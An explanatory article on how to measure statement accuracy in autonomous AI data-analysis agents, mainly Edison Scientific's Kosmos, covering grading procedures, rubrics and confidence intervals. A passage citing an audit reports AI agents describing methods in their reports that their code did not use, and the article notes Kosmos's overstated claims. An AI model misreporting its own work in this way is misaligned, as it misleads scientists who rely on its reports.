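# Statement accuracy in long-running AI data-analysis agents

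## What a long run produces and what accuracy can mean

Long-running AI data-analysis agents are programs that take a research question and a dataset, work for hours without supervision, and return a written report. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes analysis code, runs it, and chooses the next step based on the output. A report can contain dozens of claims, and a scientist who wants to build on it needs to know how many are right. Statement accuracy is the share of checked statements that the checkers judge correct, where a statement is one claim that somebody can check by itself.

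Much of the public evidence concerns Kosmos, a system that Edison Scientific released in November 2025. In the company's launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say that earlier agents could take only a small number of steps because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In the technical paper, also titled *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how the system addresses this limit by dividing the work into many short pieces and connecting them through a store of summaries.

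### How a Kosmos run works

A run is the whole investigation. It starts when a scientist supplies an objective and a dataset, and ends with the final report. In one run that Mitchener and colleagues published, the dataset contained chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice, and the objective was to find the metabolic changes that might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury.

Kosmos then works in cycles of up to ten tasks, some for an agent that analyses data and some for an agent that searches the scientific literature. A rollout is one agent's attempt at one assigned task, from instruction to result. Each data-analysis rollout produces a Jupyter notebook, a document containing both code and its output. Kosmos writes summaries of the results into a shared record, which Edison calls a world model, and queries it to propose the next cycle's tasks. In the mouse run, one rollout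 picked out the metabolism of nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) as the most affected pathway. Other rollouts followed this up by comparing raw materials with finished products and testing whether fresh synthesis could explain the pattern.

The cycles stop when Kosmos classifies the objective as complete. It then writes three or four reports, in which every statement and figure cites either a notebook or a published paper.

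A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data-analysis rollouts that execute 42,000 lines of code in total, and 36 literature rollouts that read 1,500 papers in total. Each analysis rollout therefore averages about 250 lines, and each literature rollout about 40 papers. No single rollout is especially large, but their number makes a run difficult for a reader to follow.

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a typical discovery narrative, the account of one finding, contains 25 claims and draws on 8 or 9 rollouts. They are unclear about how narratives relate to reports. They write in one place that a run ends in three or four reports, and in another that a report contains three or four narratives. If both descriptions refer to the same documents, a run would end in 75 to 100 claims based on at most 36 of about 200 rollouts. More than four fifths of the rollouts would then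 go uncited, and the reader would see only what Kosmos selected from a much larger body of results.

Checking even the cited part is slow. Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert needs two hours to complete one analysis notebook, so redoing the work behind a single narrative could take two working days. They also wrote that no automated method could reliably determine whether a claim was accurate, novel and significant.

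Other systems share the basic design. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), parallel workers import one another's distilled conclusions at the start of each cycle and publish their own at the end, while the detailed logs stay in each worker's folder. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes Edison's successor to the 2025 version, which it calls "Legacy Kosmos". The successor keeps the world model inside a persistent code-writing agent, which discusses the work with the scientist as it goes. The accuracy figures in the 2025 paper are for the older design.

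### One statement, from rollout to report

An invented example shows what can happen to a claim as it passes through such a system. A scientist supplies blood measurements from 40 mice, half old and half young, on two diets and asks what the diets change. One rollout compares 60 proteins between the diets in the old mice. In the notebook, the level of one of these, protein P, is 12% higher on diet B (95% confidence interval 1% to 23%, p = 0.03).

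A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of the study. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.

The summary in the shared record is "Diet B raises protein P by 12% (p = 0.03)." A literature rollout in the next cycle finds papers that link protein P to liver inflammation. The final report then contains the sentence "Diet B raises protein P by 12%, indicating early liver inflammation", with links to the notebook and a paper.

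The problem may start in the notebook. Suppose the measurements are in one table and the diets in another, and the code joins the two by row order instead of by the animals' identification numbers. This pairs some mice with the wrong diet, but the code runs without an error message and prints an ordinary-looking result.

In other cases the analysis is sound but the summary leaves out important information. Here it leaves out the words "in old mice", the interval, whose lower end was close to zero, and the other 59 proteins. Leaving out the other proteins matters because, even if the diets changed nothing, about three of 60 comparisons would still be expected to produce a p-value below 0.05. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, treats loss of information during summarisation as a separate failure from weak execution of an experiment.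 The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies, and better analysis code would not have kept "in old mice" in the summary. Since later tasks start from the summary, a mistake in it can spread to other rollouts.

The model can introduce further errors when it writes the report. It may give protein P a figure that belongs to protein Q, taken from a neighbouring notebook. It may also word a claim more strongly than the results allow. "Indicating early liver inflammation" rests on one borderline difference and a few papers about other animals, and the independent scientists who evaluated Kosmos remarked that it tended to make excessively strong claims. In either case, the sentence keeps its two links and looks as well supported as any other.

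### Four things "accurate" might mean

Somebody who calls a statement accurate may have any of four properties in mind, and a statement can have one without the next.

A number is traceable when the recorded output of the right experiment contains it. In another of the published runs, Kosmos analysed maps of the nervous systems of five species. It reported that the number of synapses grows with the length of a neuron's branches according to a power law in seven of eight datasets, and cited a rollout labelled r9. A reader can check traceability without knowing any neuroscience by opening r9, finding the eight fits and counting those that follow a power law.

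An analysis is reproducible when somebody else, starting from the same data, gets the same result. One Kosmos statement from the study of cooled mice failed this test. It described a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and a class of membrane fats in the mice that researchers had kept warm. An expert who redid the analysis found a slight correlation with a p-value of about 0.3, and suspected that the agent had mixed up the values of some of the mice. Rerunning the agent's notebook would probably have returned the strong correlation again, so reproducing an analysis gives much protection against this kind of mistake only when it means writing new code.

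Truth about the world requires more than either. In the nervous-system run, Kosmos rescaled the measurements and found that the curves for different species fell onto a single line. It then compared pairs of curves with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and rejected the idea that they were similar. Mitchener and colleagues call that rejection erroneous. A likely reason is sample size, since with enough neurons the test will detect gaps far too small to matter. Anyone who repeats the test on the same data should get the same rejection, but the biological conclusion would still be wrong.

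An accurate claim may still not be worth making. In the cooled mice, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid, against 30.0% in the mice that stayed warm. The difference was statistically significant, but the untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos proposed a mechanism of adaptation to cold based on this one-point gap, and the expert who assessed the passage doubted that the gap meant anything. Rodriques and Hinks concede that Kosmos often pursues "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings".

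Edison's own evaluation rated 79.4% of a sample of 102 statements as accurate. For data-analysis statements, the experts tried to reproduce the result with their own code. For literature statements, they looked for support in published papers. Interpretation statements combine results by inference, and the experts judged whether the inference was reasonable, assuming the surrounding results were correct. Statements could pass all these checks and still rest on a dataset that misrepresents the world, or describe findings that nobody needs. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation, noting that their evaluation does not capture whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to yield new or interesting insights.

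### What a citation to code secures

Kosmos links each statement to its source, which is a strength. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on another research system, compares that system with Kosmos and describes the material behind these links. Kosmos supplied 50 packages, one for each rollout, with the executed notebook, a transcript and the files that the code had generated. An ordinary coding agent in the same comparison left one unstructured folder of logs, scripts and data. Finding the code behind a claim is clearly quicker with Kosmos's packages. However, a citation only helps readers find the source, and the other three properties need separate checks.

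A link to a notebook shows that some code exists and presumably ran once, but not that the run can be reproduced. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% release their code, while only 38% release the execution records or random seeds (the starting values that fix a program's chance decisions) needed to repeat a run. As they point out, even a complete record only lets an outsider repeat the run under the recorded settings. It does not confirm that those settings match the write-up, or that the code computed the reported number on the stated data. For example, an exact rerun of the protein P notebook would assign the same mice to the wrong diet again.

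An AI agent's reported numbers can be reproducible even when its description of how it got them is wrong. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 repositories of code and results that AI agents had produced along with written reports. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but in 8 of those the code did not match what the agent had claimed to do. The paper also describes a report that credited a fall in prediction error, from 0.1829 to 0.1539, to one statistical technique when the code used another. The paper adds that a repository can match its report in every detail and still rest on flawed assumptions or a poor experimental design.

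Whether a statement is true depends on facts outside the notebook. In the mouse run, Kosmos correlated nucleotides with the raw materials for making them, found no strong relationship, and ruled out new synthesis as the explanation. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and telling synthesis from recycling requires measurements over time. Even if the code were flawless, the data would not support the conclusion. Ding and colleagues describe a related problem in simulated social experiments, where language models stand in for human participants. The simulated effects tend to point in the right direction but are too large, which can only be discovered by comparing them with results from real people.

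No line of code computes whether a finding matters, either. A program can report that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was a person who knew the field who judged that one percentage point of membrane fat is too little to explain anything.

### Precision, recall and F1 score

Human and automated checkers make mistakes too, and three standard measures describe how well a checker finds errors. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are wrong. Recall is the share of all the wrong items that it flags. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low whenever either is low.

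Recall means little without precision. Shen and colleagues tested one automated checker on their 96 repositories, 28 of which had at least one mismatch between report and code. The checker caught all 28, a recall of 100%, but their figures imply that it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, so its precision was about 30% and its F1 score 46%.

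## Sampling statements and having experts grade them

To measure accuracy with expert grading, evaluators choose a set of reports, split them into statements, label each statement by type, draw a sample, hide the agent's code and citations, and have experts in the field grade the sample. Each of these choices can raise or lower the resulting percentage. Edison's evaluation of Kosmos shows how, because the company published its instructions to the graders as well as the percentages.

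### Steps, findings or statements

An evaluator must first decide what to count, and one option is the agent's steps. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that receives a dataset without a research question. The system proposes hypotheses, tests them with code, and spends more effort where earlier results have changed a language model's beliefs. Two annotators reviewed 175 experiments from a run on a single dataset. They judged whether each experiment was valid, meaning that the available data allowed it and that it would help to confirm the hypothesis, and whether the code carried out the plan. They rated 98.6% of the experiments valid and 98.0% of the implementations faithful. Their agreement on the two questions, corrected for chance, was 0.97 and 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.

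Those numbers are weak evidence of whether the system's conclusions were right, because neither annotator had to judge that. In the paper's main tests, each run covered 500 hypotheses. If all 500 were false, about 25 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, even if every experiment were valid and all the code followed the plan. The check was also lenient, because the annotators were co-authors of the paper and their screen showed a review summary for each experiment. The system's reviewer program assesses whether the code followed the plan, so the annotators had probably read its answer before giving their own.

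An evaluator can also count whole findings. Edison asked seven academic groups how many findings in a Kosmos report they considered valuable, how novel these findings were, and how much reasoning they had required. The questionnaire had no item on correctness. An average finding contains 25 claims, so a group could reasonably value one that had several errors.

*Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 51 tasks in which an agent earns one or two points for each intermediate result and five for correctly supporting or rejecting a hypothesis. This scoring works because experts have prepared the answers in advance. A scientist who gives an agent new data has no answer key, so the agent's statements have to be graded one at a time. Each statement can be right or wrong on its own and is small enough for one expert to check.

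### Choosing reports and splitting them

The safest way to choose reports is to draw them at random from all of a system's finished runs. Mitchener and colleagues used three reports that they call representative. They do not name the reports or explain the choice, but one was evidently the study of cooled mice, since the published grading instructions are about it.

The choice matters because separate runs of Kosmos on the same data may arrive at different discoveries, and the direction of the research depends on how the scientist words the objective. Rodriques and Hinks say the company often runs Kosmos several times on one objective to see the different routes it takes.

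People also stepped in during some of the runs in the paper. With a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, the team compared the discoveries after 8 cycles with those after 35, preferred the earlier set, and wrote new titles and summaries by hand before generating the final report. For a run on solar cells, the data description included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated fill factors, a measure of how well a cell performs. It is unclear whether either report was among the three. A scientist with a new dataset would get neither kind of help, so an accuracy figure meant for that scientist should come from runs without it.

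The next step is to split each report into statements that someone can check separately. Compound sentences make this difficult. Kosmos wrote that carnosine, the small molecule from the mouse study, has specialised roles at the cell membrane, where it binds metals and removes certain by-products of fat oxidation. The expert agreed that carnosine binds metals, doubted that it has a special role at the membrane, and found little evidence that it removes those by-products. Edison presents this as one refuted statement. Splitting it into three would have given one supported statement and two refuted ones.

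The way graders treat claims with several parts can greatly change the measured accuracy. Suppose each part of a three-part claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A strict grader, who passes a claim only if every part is right, would report 73% accuracy. A lenient grader, who passes a claim if at least two parts are right, would report 97%. If the evaluator first splits each claim into its parts, both graders would report 90%.

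Splitting a report into too many statements can inflate its average accuracy. For example, the number of mice, the number of groups and the name of the statistical test can become three separate statements that are trivial and nearly always right. Splitting can also remove a claim's conditions. If a report says "Diet B raises protein P in old mice" and a grader receives only "Diet B raises protein P", the grader may refute something the report never claimed. Edison told its graders that it had tried to make each statement checkable by itself, and it gave them the full report in case something was confusing. A written rule for splitting would be even better, especially if a second person applied it to one of the reports and got roughly the same list.

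### Labelling and sampling by type

A Kosmos run on scarring of the heart muscle shows why the type of statement matters. Kosmos used genetic data to look for proteins that might influence the scarring. Of the 32 proteins it listed, 31 were also on the list that human analysts got from the same data. It then proposed a mechanism for the top protein, in which a genetic variant disrupts a site where a particular small RNA molecule binds, but databases of predicted binding sites show no such site at that position. A single score for the whole discovery would hide that the statistical result closely matched the human analysis while the mechanism lacked support.

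The label also determines how a statement is checked. Under Edison's instructions, a grader repeats the computation behind a data-analysis statement but does no analysis for an interpretation. For example, if the invented sentence "Diet B raises protein P by 12%, indicating early liver inflammation" were labelled an interpretation, nobody would check the 12%. Splitting the sentence at the comma and labelling each half before grading starts prevents this.

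Once the statements are labeled by type, the evaluator can sample each type separately. If a report has 60 data-analysis statements, 30 literature statements and 10 interpretations, a random sample of 30 would contain only about three interpretations, too few to estimate their accuracy reliably. The evaluator can instead draw ten of each type, then weight the three accuracy rates by 60, 30 and 10 to get the overall percentage. Without the weights, interpretations would count for a third of the result, even though they are a tenth of the report.

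Edison extracted 102 statements first and then determined the type of each, according to Mitchener and colleagues. They describe the statements as a random sample in their instructions but do not explain how they drew it. If each of the three reports held three or four discovery narratives of about 25 claims, the full set contained 225 to 300 claims, and the experts graded between a third and a half of them.

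### Hiding the agent's work

Edison's graders received the dataset, the report with its figures, and a list of statements, but not the code or the cited papers. For each data-analysis statement, they had to write their own analysis in Python and submit the notebook. The report still contained its links, so the blinding depended partly on graders obeying the instruction not to follow them.

There is a strong case for hiding the code from the experts, because someone who reads a notebook from top to bottom tends to accept its starting point. In the protein P example, every line after the faulty join would look sensible. But an expert who starts again from the raw tables has a fair chance of joining them correctly.

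The drawback is that the expert learns that two analyses disagree, but not why. The notebook should therefore be released after the verdict is recorded, so that someone can find the cause and correct the verdict if the expert made the mistake.

Edison's procedure did not remove other influences on the graders. They read the report before judging its statements, so they knew what the answer was supposed to be, and they knew that an AI system had produced it. An evaluator can measure such effects by mixing in statements with known answers, for example findings from a careful human analysis of the same data and statements with a number or direction changed. If experts support many of the altered statements, they are grading too generously. Refuting many of the human findings means either that they are too harsh or that competent people in the field often disagree. Mitchener and colleagues report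 no such controls, so the score a human analyst would have received from the same graders is unknown.

### What the graders found

The experts supported 81 of the 102 statements, or 79.4%.

| Type of statement | What the expert did | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis with new code | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
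| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues publish only the percentages and the total of 102, but the counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit them. Interpretations scored more than 20 percentage points below either of the other types, but there were only 19 of them, so a single changed verdict would move their score by about five points.

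The overall accuracy of 79.4% depends on the mix of statement types. Slightly over half of the sample consisted of data-analysis statements, which were the most accurate. If half of a report's statements were interpretations and the rest were split equally between the other types, about 71% would be accurate, assuming the same accuracy for each type. Accuracy should therefore be lower than 79.4% in a speculative report and somewhat higher in a plain statistical summary.

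One published example of a data-analysis statement that passed concerned betaine and carnosine, two substances whose levels rose and fell together in the cooled mice, with a correlation of 0.910. Kosmos reported that the correlation dropped to 0.744 and lost significance (p = 0.149) once it controlled for a third substance, D-xylitol. The expert reproduced the figures exactly, so the statement was accurate. But the p-value is consistent with a group of six mice, and in a group that small, a correlation of 0.744 cannot reach significance after such a control. The loss of significance therefore doesn't show that D-xylitol explains the link.

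The refuted example is Kosmos's claim that carnosine correlated "very strongly and significantly" with the membrane fats in the warm mice. The expert blamed the claim on mixed-up values and got a p-value of about 0.3, which was enough to refute it. With five animals, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.6, so it does not show that carnosine and the membrane fats are unrelated.

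The graders' instructions mistakenly list six mice in this warm group, while the paper and the data description given to Kosmos list five. The expert may still be right, but the error is a good reason to check the agent's notebook for the swapped values after a refutation. Mitchener and colleagues do not report that anyone did.

### How the rubrics treat borderline cases

For each type of statement, Edison wrote a rubric, which is a written rule for choosing a verdict. Every rubric used the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "unsure". These correspond roughly to supported, false and uncertain, but the boundaries between them differ by statement type.

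For data analysis, experts marked a statement "supported" if their own analysis reproduced the claim and "refuted" if it contradicted the claim. The numbers did not have to match exactly as long as the central idea was right. If an expert repeated the protein P comparison and found an increase of 7% instead of 12%, the statement could still count as supported. The 85.5% therefore measures only how often the central idea was right. Some tolerance is sensible, because two competent analysts may handle outliers differently or put the data on different scales. But a scientist who plans an experiment around a 12% effect needs that number to be accurate. Graders could give one verdict on the direction of an effect and another on whether its size falls within a margin the evaluator set beforehand.

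Under the same rubric, experts were to answer "unsure" if their own results were unclear or not significant. This is the right response in a small dataset, since failing to find an effect in five mice is weak evidence that there is none. But when an agent reports an effect that does not exist, a careful analyst who looks for it will usually find nothing significant, and the rubric treats that result as doubt about the claim instead of evidence against it. The rule did not apply to the carnosine claim because the agent had explicitly called the result significant. A vaguer version, that carnosine "tended to fall" as the fats rose, would have agreed in direction with the expert's result and might well have been graded "unsure" or even "supported". The rubric therefore favors cautious wording, which may be fair, but it also favors vague wording.

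Literature statements failed if any part was obviously wrong. If some parts had support and others were ambiguous, the grader could mark the whole statement as supported, so readers could not tell which parts the literature backed. But the rubric was strict in counting any claim that the literature did not support as "refuted". For example, the expert found little evidence that carnosine removes the by-products but cited no experiment that disproved the idea, so "uncertain" would arguably have described that part better.

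Edison required graders to explain their verdicts and cite specific papers, so readers can check the evidence. One literature statement graded as supported was that peptides imitating a protein called ASPN weaken a particular signal inside cells. The expert wrote that multiple experimental models in breast cancer and heart tissue had demonstrated this, but the two references given are the same paper in two formats. The verdict may still be correct, but a second grader would want to see the other models.

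The experts who graded interpretations took the surrounding results as given, from a summary that Edison supplied, so their grades reflect only the quality of the reasoning. One statement that passed argued that the link between betaine and carnosine was an effect of temperature. The expert accepted this because the cooled and the warm mice had both received the same activation of brain cells, which left temperature as the main difference between them. The argument would still have passed if the correlation had come from mixed-up values.

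The 57.9% is therefore a conditional figure, the chance that an inference is reasonable given that its starting point is right. An interpretation is sound all the way from data to conclusion only if both hold. Suppose the starting point is right as often as data-analysis statements were, and that errors at the two stages are independent:

0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.495

On these assumptions, about half of the interpretations would be sound. If an interpretation needed two separate results to be right, the figure would fall to about 42%. Independence is a rough assumption, because two results that share a faulty table will often be wrong together, so the second adds little risk. Kosmos may also base its interpretations on its more secure results. The calculation is still useful because readers can easily mistake 57.9% for the share of Kosmos's interpretations that are true.

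The context given to experts was not always separate from the conclusion they were grading. For the refuted claim about membrane fats, the expert had to accept a summary that already described the shift as "consistent with a strategic adaptation to maintain membrane fluidity", an interpretation close to the one being tested. The expert refuted the claim anyway, but ended by remarking that there was not enough information to judge it. The rubric called for "unsure" when key information was missing.

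Mitchener and colleagues think the low score is likely due to Kosmos confusing statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The membrane-fat claim fits this explanation, since Kosmos built a mechanism on a significant difference of one percentage point. But the rubric's test was whether an inference was reasonable, not whether it was valuable, and an inference can fail that test for other reasons, such as ignoring the control group or claiming a cause where the data show only an association. The evaluators' complaint that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims would explain the score about as well. Only eight interpretations were refuted, so listing the expert's reason for each would settle most of the question, but the paper gives the reason for only one.

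### Unsure answers and the people behind the grades

Edison reviewed every "unsure" answer after the graders had submitted their work, so the published results contain no "unsure" category. The reviewers checked whether the expert had been unable to do the analysis or the statement was malformed or incomplete. If the problem was in the statement, they clarified it or supplied more information, and the expert then had to choose between "supported" and "refuted".

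This procedure keeps statements that would otherwise be discarded, and a grader's confusion over a badly extracted sentence is not evidence about Kosmos's accuracy. But it changes what the percentage measures, because customers read the original wording with nobody to clarify it. If a statement was ambiguous in the report and the expert supported only the clarified version, the percentage makes the report look better than it would to a customer. The clarifier also has to decide what Kosmos meant, and may well choose the reading that the data support. Recording the verdicts from both before and after clarification would avoid the problem.

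Mitchener and colleagues do not explain what happened to "unsure" answers when the expert could not do the analysis, or when the expert completed it and got an unclear or insignificant result. The second case was a listed reason for answering "unsure" but fits neither of the reviewers' two categories. Edison may have asked another expert, pressed for a verdict or dropped the statement. Dropping such statements would tend to raise the score, because they are likely to include false positives.

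The size of the effect cannot be estimated because the paper does not report the number of unsure answers. It also does not report how many graders there were or how often they agreed with each other. The contributions list names ten authors who scientifically evaluated Kosmos's output. One of them works at Edison and another at FutureHouse, the organisation Edison emerged from. Several others supplied the datasets for the published discoveries. The list does not separate the people who graded the 102 statements from those who assessed whole discoveries, so it does not show whether the graders were independent scientists, as the paper describes them.

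Agreement between graders matters most where the task requires judgement. In the AutoDiscovery study, for example, agreement between annotators was 0.97 on whether an experiment was valid and 0.75 on whether two hypotheses were duplicates. In a separate study, Agarwal and colleagues asked people with advanced degrees about their beliefs to find out which results surprised them, and agreement ranged from 0.51 to 0.71. Deciding whether an inference is reasonable is probably closer to this last task than to judging whether an experiment is valid. If Edison's graders agreed only moderately on interpretations, part of the gap between 57.9% and the other scores could be due to which grader assessed which statement. Having a second expert grade a quarter of the statements would have taken relatively little time. At the two hours per notebook that Mitchener and colleagues assume elsewhere, repeating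 all 55 data analyses would take about 110 hours, and judging 19 interpretations without any analysis would take far less.

Edison was involved at nearly every stage. Rodriques and Hinks credit one colleague with leading the design of the evaluations and another with coordinating the human graders. Edison's team also chose the reports, extracted the statements and reviewed the unsure answers. None of this is evidence of bias, and Edison published a weak score for interpretations and examples of its system's mistakes, both of which it could have left out. An outside group with no stake in the result could remove doubt about bias by making these choices itself.

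### Figures published since

Edison's later descriptions of the result are looser than the original. In the launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks write that 79.4% of Kosmos's conclusions are accurate. That figure covers statements of every kind, and the type closest to what most people would call a conclusion scored 57.9%. In May 2026, Laurent and colleagues credited Kosmos with "80% reproducibility". Strictly, reproducibility applies only to the data-analysis statements, which scored 85.5%. They describe no new evaluation, and the 80% appears beside other claims from 2025, such as the 1,500 papers per run, so it is almost certainly the 79.4% rounded up.

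Edison Scientific's undated *FAQ* puts expert agreement at "above 75%" for analytical outputs such as data analysis. It gives no sample size or method, and it covers the company's agents in general. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page, updated in October 2026, lists results for 20 AI models on computational biology tasks the size of a research study. These scores help in choosing a model, but they do not measure the share of correct statements in a Kosmos report.

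The 79.4% figure and its three components date from November 2025. These documents and White and colleagues' account of the successor system contain no later grading of Kosmos's statements. The successor may be more accurate, since the underlying models have improved, or it may make different mistakes.

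## What the percentage says about a whole report

The 79.4% figure comes from 102 statements in three reports. A scientist with a different report needs to know how much chance could have affected that figure, and how many errors it implies among several dozen claims.

### The margin of error

Another random sample from the same reports would probably have given a slightly different score. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p among n statements is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly in small samples. If experts supported ten statements out of ten, it would give 100% with no margin at all. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a better formula, which Wilson introduced in 1927:

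( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Ten out of ten then gives a range of 72% to 100%, which is much more believable.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's interval stayed close to its target even in much smaller samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also ranks Wilson's interval among the two best for yes-or-no grades, and the paper's software uses Wilson's by default.

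With the counts inferred from the percentages that Mitchener and colleagues published, Wilson's formula gives these ranges for Kosmos:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74 to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64 to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36 to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71 to 86% |

The interval for interpretations is so wide that Kosmos might get most of them wrong or three quarters of them right. Interpretations still seem to be less accurate than data-analysis statements. The gap between the two is 28 points, and combining their Wilson intervals gives a range of 5 to 50 points. The three-point gap between data-analysis and literature statements could easily be due to chance.

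These intervals account only for chance variation in which statements the experts graded. They do not account for grading mistakes or for how "unsure" answers were handled.

### Why 102 statements count for fewer

Wilson's formula assumes that statements are independent, but statements from one report share a dataset and an objective. They often share a notebook too, since each cited rollout supports about three claims on average. In the protein P example, joining the tables in the wrong order would invalidate every comparison between the diets. If one expert grades a whole report, that person's strictness also affects the grades of all its statements.

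Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which such similarity inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of statements per report, and r is the correlation between the verdicts on two statements from the same report. The statements are independent if r is 0, while if r is 1, every statement in a report gets the same verdict, so grading one is enough.

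Edison's sample averaged 34 statements per report. With r at 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 33 × 0.05 = 2.65, so the 102 statements carry as much information as about 38 independent ones. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, replaces n in Wilson's method with this effective sample size. The interval for overall accuracy then widens from 71–86% to about 64–89%. With r at 0.1, the effective sample is 24 statements and the interval is 60–91%.

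The assumed r of 0.05 is probably low. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined three language-model tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Allowing for the groups multiplied the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. If the groups in each test are about equal in size, these factors correspond to r of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Statements spread over a long report may be less alike than questions about a single passage, but they would have to be much less alike to bring r down to 0.05.

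Researchers often ignore such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. For Kosmos, an r of 0.05 would make the simple standard error 39% too small.

Three reports are too few to estimate r. Mitchener and colleagues do not give each report's score, but suppose the experts had supported 24, 27 and 30 statements out of 34, which matches the reported total. A standard calculation shows that those scores would be compatible with any r from 0 to about 0.65. An evaluator could avoid estimating r by treating each report's score as a single observation, but the margin of error would be 22 points either way, and the upper limit would exceed 100%.

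Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual corrections for grouped data also fail when the sample is small. They recommend a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a starting assumption about plausible values. In their model, the accuracy of each group, here a report, varies around the system's overall accuracy. However, their default starting assumption gives almost no probability to an r below 0.1. With many reports, the data would outweigh this assumption, but with three, the assumption would largely determine the width of the interval. An evaluator should choose the starting assumption deliberately and show the result under at least one alternative.

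How much the similarity between statements within a report matters depends on which reports the percentage describes. If it describes only the three reports that Edison chose, the similarity doesn't widen the interval. Assuming the experts drew the statements at random, the interval is roughly 73 to 85%, which is narrower than Wilson's because they graded at least a third of the statements in those reports. But that interval doesn't apply to a report that nobody has graded, which is what a customer wants to know about.

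Three reports can cover at most three fields, while the published discoveries alone range from solar cells to the genetics of diabetes. Mitchener and colleagues note that Kosmos does not do well with raw images or raw sequencing files, so its accuracy may be lower there. Accuracy may also depend on run length, since Rodriques and Hinks say Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations the longer it runs. A formula can't correct for fields and run lengths missing from the sample.

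### Adjusting for the mix of statements

A reader can adjust the average for the kind of report at hand. If D, L and I are the shares of data-analysis, literature and interpretation statements, the expected accuracy is:

0.855 × D + 0.821 × L + 0.579 × I

In Edison's sample the shares were 54%, 27% and 19%, which gives the published accuracy of 79.4%. If the three types were equally common, the formula would give 75%. If interpretations made up 60% of the statements and the other types 20% each, it would give 68%. Every ten percentage points added to the share of interpretations, taken equally from the other two types, lowers the expected accuracy by about 2.6 points.

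When a report consists mostly of interpretations, the adjusted figure is less certain than the original because it depends mainly on the 19 interpretations that the experts graded. The 68% has a margin of about 14 points either way, even before allowing for similarity among statements in the same report. The formula also assumes that each type of statement is as accurate in a speculative report as in a cautious one. That may be too generous, since an agent that speculates more may also do so on weaker evidence.

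### From one statement to a whole narrative

Few people use a single statement from a Kosmos report. They read a whole narrative of about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of those claims are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a narrative contains none is:

0.794²⁵ ≈ 0.003

That is about 0.3%, or one narrative in 300. Most narratives would have between two and nine errors. A document with three or four narratives would have 15 to 21 errors on average.

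These numbers change little across the interval for the true accuracy. At 86%, the average narrative would still have three or four wrong claims, and only about one in 40 would have none. Readers should therefore expect errors in nearly every narrative, even though the score seems high. For half of all narratives to be free of errors, statement accuracy would have to reach 97.3%.

Clustering changes how errors are distributed across narratives, but not their average number. In the extreme case, where all 25 claims in a narrative are right or wrong together, 79% of narratives would be perfect and 21% entirely wrong, and the average would still be about five errors. In more realistic cases, the model that Bowyer and colleagues use puts the chance of a flawless narrative at 2.7% if r is 0.05 and 16% if r is 0.2. Some narratives would then be much better than the average suggests, and others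 much worse.

An error makes other claims from the same rollout more suspect. If errors are independent, finding one wrong claim leaves the chance that another is wrong at 21%, but if r is 0.2, that chance rises to 36%. A scientist who finds a mistake should therefore check the other claims from that rollout before moving on to a different part of the report.

Counting errors also gives each one equal weight, however serious it is. In a published run on ageing mouse brains, Kosmos looked for reasons why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which Alzheimer's disease affects early, are so vulnerable. It reported that genes for flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane, become less active in these neurons with age. It also reported that genes for engulfing other cells become more active in the brain's immune cells. Published papers describe the fat as an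 "eat me" signal when it is exposed on the outside of a cell. Kosmos inferred that the immune cells remove neurons that have lost their flippases.

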